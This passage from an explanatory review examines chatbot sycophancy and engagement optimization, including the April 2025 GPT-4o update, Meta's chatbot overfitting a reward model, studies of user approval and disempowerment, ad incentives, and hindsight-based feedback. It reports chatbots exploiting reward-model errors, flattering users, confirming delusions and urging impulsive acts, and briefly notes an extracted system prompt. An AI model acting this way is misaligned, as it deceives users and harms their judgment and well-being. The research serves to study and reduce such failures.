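Version 12 was the exception, with breadth almost unchanged and depth down 2.9%. A reward model trained on public conversations had scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, a higher win rate than the 50–65% of successful versions. Under a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, its win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had overfitted to the first reward model by learning to exploit its errors. They now treat a large gap between the two models' win rates as a warning. They also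 keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%.

The team could spot this failure because engagement fell. A version that increased engagement by harming people would pass the same check.

Nie and colleagues describe the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but none of the measures they list tracks users' well-being. The measures include reply length, emojis, refusals and how well the model stays in character. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, but this reflects the chatbot's tone, not the user's mood. The team also treats a fall in preachy replies as an improvement. It may well be one, but a chatbot that stopped warning people about risks, as Williams and colleagues' therapy model did, could also score well. Safety filters screened individual messages, and testers tried to provoke unsafe behavior before each release,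 but neither check would show whether someone had become lonelier or more dependent over several months.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them excessively. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

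OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, is the company's fullest explanation of the April update. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable replies, and that the updated model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

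An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs-ups carry 15% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.73. If better memory then makes the flattery more personal and raises its thumbs-up score to 1.0, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.745 to 0.74. Without the thumbs-up reward, the change in memory would not have affected which reply scored higher.

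The update passed OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

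### Conflicting accounts of the cause

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure by the time of the update. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions, and four employees said that users of the one it chose, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back each day.

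OpenAI and the Times differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

The Times reports that OpenAI's teams found the cause was giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's public explanation is broader but compatible with this, since the extra weight could have been the most important of several changes.

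OpenAI used return rate to choose among finished versions, which could also have favored sycophancy even if return rate was not a reward in training. This is a much slower form of the selection among recommenders that Krueger and colleagues simulated. It can favor any trait that brings people back, even one that doesn't help them.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt used with the update, which told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. OpenAI first responded by changing the prompt, which it said reduced much of the harm. That is consistent with the prompt having contributed, but a new prompt can also restrain a tendency that came from training.

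ChatGPT was sycophantic even before the update. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but the Times reports that this version, released in late March, was also sycophantic. The company kept it to preserve improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The thumbs-up reward added in April therefore cannot explain all of the problem. User preferences may still have contributed earlier. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o updates on millions of users' choices between pairs of replies.

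Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports how much weight the thumbs-up reward had. To isolate its effect, OpenAI would have to compare the update with an otherwise identical model trained without that reward, and neither reports such a comparison. The effect on users' mental health is even harder to establish. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had a crisis while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for problems that developed over months.

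### User signals after the rollback

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared more about whether people achieved what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product often meant success. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are a reasonable measure of usefulness when people come back with new tasks, but people who have become dependent on the chatbot also return every day. OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback, without giving details, and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

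The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users found it cold, and protests led the company to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The goal shows commercial pressure to increase use, but a company can pursue such a goal in many ways, and they do not report that daily use became a training reward.

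More direct evidence about training came in December 2025, when *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that Altman had told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. According to the article, an earlier shift toward such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic but had also greatly increased daily users, an increase that one person who had worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". Altman reportedly believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the approach. OpenAI still missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

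By the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania to its standard pre-release review. A model can now fail for encouraging dependence even if users like it, which addresses a gap that the April update had exposed. User preferences still influenced the models' personality. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI also let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot was.

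OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, citing declining use. Officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was hard to contain, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by The Decoder. By October 2026, the company was placing more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when warranted, according to *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.

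Researchers and executives at both companies have shown interest in making further use of these signals. Han and colleagues propose retention and trust as future training signals at Meta, and Nie and colleagues call for more research on using user signals in reinforcement learning. In its statements about its safeguards, OpenAI does not specify how much weight thumbs-ups or return visits now carry in training or in choosing which version to release.

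## 2025 to 2026: what users reward, and the comparison with social media

The figures from Meta and OpenAI show how users reacted on average to a new version of a chatbot, but not whether people approve of the particular replies that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this question in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

### How users rated potentially harmful conversations

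The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values or what they did afterwards. The study therefore mostly measures disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will lead to one of these outcomes. It takes three forms:

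- Reality distortion potential: the chatbot may leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that relatives are spying on them.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a breakup message that the chatbot wrote.

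Language models screened 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 and graded the relevant ones from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common severe form, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate of moderate or severe cases across all three forms was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in software development. Most reality distortion came from the chatbot sycophantically agreeing with something the user already believed, and the chatbot rarely invented the falsehood itself. Actual harm was harder to detect, but 0.048% of transcripts indicated that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it.

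To study approval, the researchers drew a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation, for all three forms. The share was also above average when users had actually come to believe something false. People usually don't know that a belief they hold is false, so they have no reason to press thumbs-down. The share was well below average when users had acted against their values or made a judgment that was not their own, since the signs of those harms often included regret.

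These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who do not. The result shows that approval and potential harm occur together, but not that users approved because of the harmful part of a conversation.

Developers rarely train on raw thumbs-ups alone, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the reward model pick the best from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering replies among its picks barely changed as the groups grew, so the reward model neither strongly favored nor strongly penalized them. It was less biased than raw user ratings would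 suggest, but optimizing against it would not remove the problem. The grading was noisy, and the prompts were not typical of ordinary use.

### Experiments with flattering advice

Ratings don't measure how flattery affects people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

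After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the approving chatbot felt more in the right than the other group, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies 9% higher, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. The researchers did not check whether anyone came back.

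The same team measured how often 11 widely used models approve of what users have done. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases when tested on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The tests ran from March to August 2025 and the newest model was GPT-5, so the figure does not cover the models of late 2026.

The experiments compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, so they cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral comparison, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

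For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day or didn't use one. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so this result needs to be replicated.

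In a separate test with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make users blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Criticism from the disapproving chatbot may therefore explain part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. The results are only loosely comparable, because this test measured how much users blamed the other person, while Cheng and colleagues measured how much users thought they themselves were in the right.

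Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. Although nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other two, a company that trained a single chatbot for everyone on such choices would still make it more sycophantic.

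### Time spent and well-being

More use is not necessarily worse for people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

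The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those free to choose their topics. Adjusting for time complicates these comparisons, because the assigned version affected how long people talked. People used the engaging voice most, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, but their average outcomes were no worse.

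The trial's most alarming finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for how they had started. This is a correlation, so heavy use may have caused these changes, or people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot more. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how they would have fared without it.

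A companion analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions found that emotional engagement was rare and concentrated in a small group. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* warns that averages across the platform may therefore hide the effects of such engagement. Averages would just as easily hide harm to the targeted 2% in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

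### The argument that chatbots will repeat social media's failures

Two critics have drawn the parallel with social media most directly. Zoë Hitzig resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in February 2026, the week it began testing ads in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay that DT Next republished. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Chatbots and Trust* (April 2026), fears that governments will fail to regulate chatbots as they failed to regulate social media. The worry behind both pieces rests on four premises:

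1. A company earns more when people use its chatbot more.
2. It judges success by proxies, such as return visits and thumbs-ups.
3. Those proxies influence training or the choice of which version to release.
4. The proxies reward replies that harm some users.

If all four hold, a company can harm people without anyone intending to.

Advertising has strengthened the link between use and income. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on August 31, 2026, that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. The company's finance chief put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads are meant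 to help cover the cost of AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

OpenAI also sells subscriptions, business products and access for developers. Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, $3 billion a year from ads is $2.50 each, while a subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year. The average understates ad revenue per person who sees ads, because not all users see them, but the comparison still shows how valuable a subscriber is. A flat subscription gives the company a reason to keep people from cancelling, but little reason to prolong a conversation, because every further reply costs money to compute. Ads can make a longer conversation worth more. They also make its content valuable, since Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what the user wants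 over several turns to choose an ad.

By Hitzig's account, OpenAI's principles require it to label ads clearly, place them below the answer and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT says. They also forbid optimizing engagement solely to earn more from ads. Hitzig expected the first ads to comply but predicted that commercial pressure would weaken the rules, as it had at Facebook, which promised users a vote on policy changes and later dropped the votes. Hitzig bases this forecast on incentives, and the essay gives no case in which an ad changed an answer.

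OpenAI and Meta have described using thumbs-ups or engagement to train models or judge new versions, which supports the second and third premises. Hitzig goes further and writes that OpenAI reportedly already optimizes for daily users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. The New York Times reporting supports only the narrower claim that return rates influenced which version OpenAI released. OpenAI says it does not aim to maximize time spent.

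For the fourth premise, good evidence shows that many people reward flattery in the short term and that flattery can affect their judgment. Evidence of lasting harm from ordinary use is much weaker. The premise also leaves out what people gain. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who already used chatbots for emotional support. Participants valued immediate, cheap help without judgment, and several had given up therapy because they could not afford it. Some also described dependence and one-sided validation, and kept using the chatbot despite their worries.

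Companies decide how much to reinforce or restrain sycophancy in their chatbots, which is enough to support the case that they are responsible for it. Schneier goes further, arguing that nothing about generative AI makes chatbots sycophantic and that companies choose to make them so. This is too strong, because Yao and colleagues found that models deferred to users' claims before any training on human preferences. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will solve the problem and suggest that regulators require audits for sycophancy before release. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, instead requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, but does not restrict what developers train for.

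The comparison also depends on social media having done serious damage, but researchers dispute how much it did. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed three large surveys and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in 2020 that people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier. Small average effects can coexist with severe harm to a few people, so neither result shows that social media is harmless, but they make it a less certain precedent than Schneier suggests.

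### How chatbots differ from feeds

A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, so it can support a belief that nobody else holds, whereas a feed can only show what someone has already posted. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found conversations in which Claude told users, over dozens of exchanges, that they really were prophets or the targets of a conspiracy. Other people can contradict a public post, but they don't see a chatbot's reply unless the user shares it.

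Memory can make a chatbot more persuasive by letting it adapt to information about a person, as the notes on users did in Williams and colleagues' experiment. But people can become attached to a chatbot without it. The chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues tested kept no memory of past conversations, and people still felt better understood by them as the weeks passed.

Other differences favor chatbots. Fang and colleagues describe how lonely people on social media compare themselves with others and fear missing out, which makes them lonelier. Talking to a chatbot gives people less occasion for either. Many people also open a chatbot to finish a task and leave when it is done. A chatbot can also encourage people to seek company elsewhere. By an automated count, about 23% of the text version's messages in the trial reminded users of the value of human connection. Whether a chatbot keeps doing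 this depends on what its developer rewards.

### Asking for ratings after the consequences

One proposed remedy keeps human feedback but changes when people give it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates advice immediately is rating a prediction of how well it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome first. In the main example, a shopping assistant, it works as follows:

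1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one.
2. Another language model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
3. An evaluator, also a language model in these experiments, compares two such interactions with their outcomes in view.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to behave as it did in the preferred interaction.

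In simplified notation, let $U(s,a)$ be the value to the customer of decision $a$ when the true state of the world is $s$. The two kinds of feedback then estimate different quantities:

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s,a)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}[U(s,a)]$$

Here $b$ is what the customer believes after the conversation, and $p$ is what the simulator predicts without seeing the conversation. False claims can raise the immediate value by making $b$ too optimistic, but because they cannot change $p$, the chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by leading the customer to a better decision. This holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot said.

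Liang and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3-8B on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, then tested both with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service once after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return the product. The researchers scored each decision as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.8.

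| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that relied on them would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. People who used the first did worse, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

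The test conditions favored the method. The researchers told participants what they needed, the chatbot's replies were written in advance, and each purchase had a clear outcome that buyers learned within minutes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop through many stages. Emotional dependence is one example. It may take months to appear, and people disagree about when reliance becomes harmful.

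Hindsight can also mislead if it comes too early. In Williams and colleagues' action-advice setting, simulated users gave some ratings after enjoying a risky choice. People who adopt a false belief may never regret it, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that most users who had acted on one did not. In such cases, the simulator would have to show evaluators a truth that the users had not discovered.
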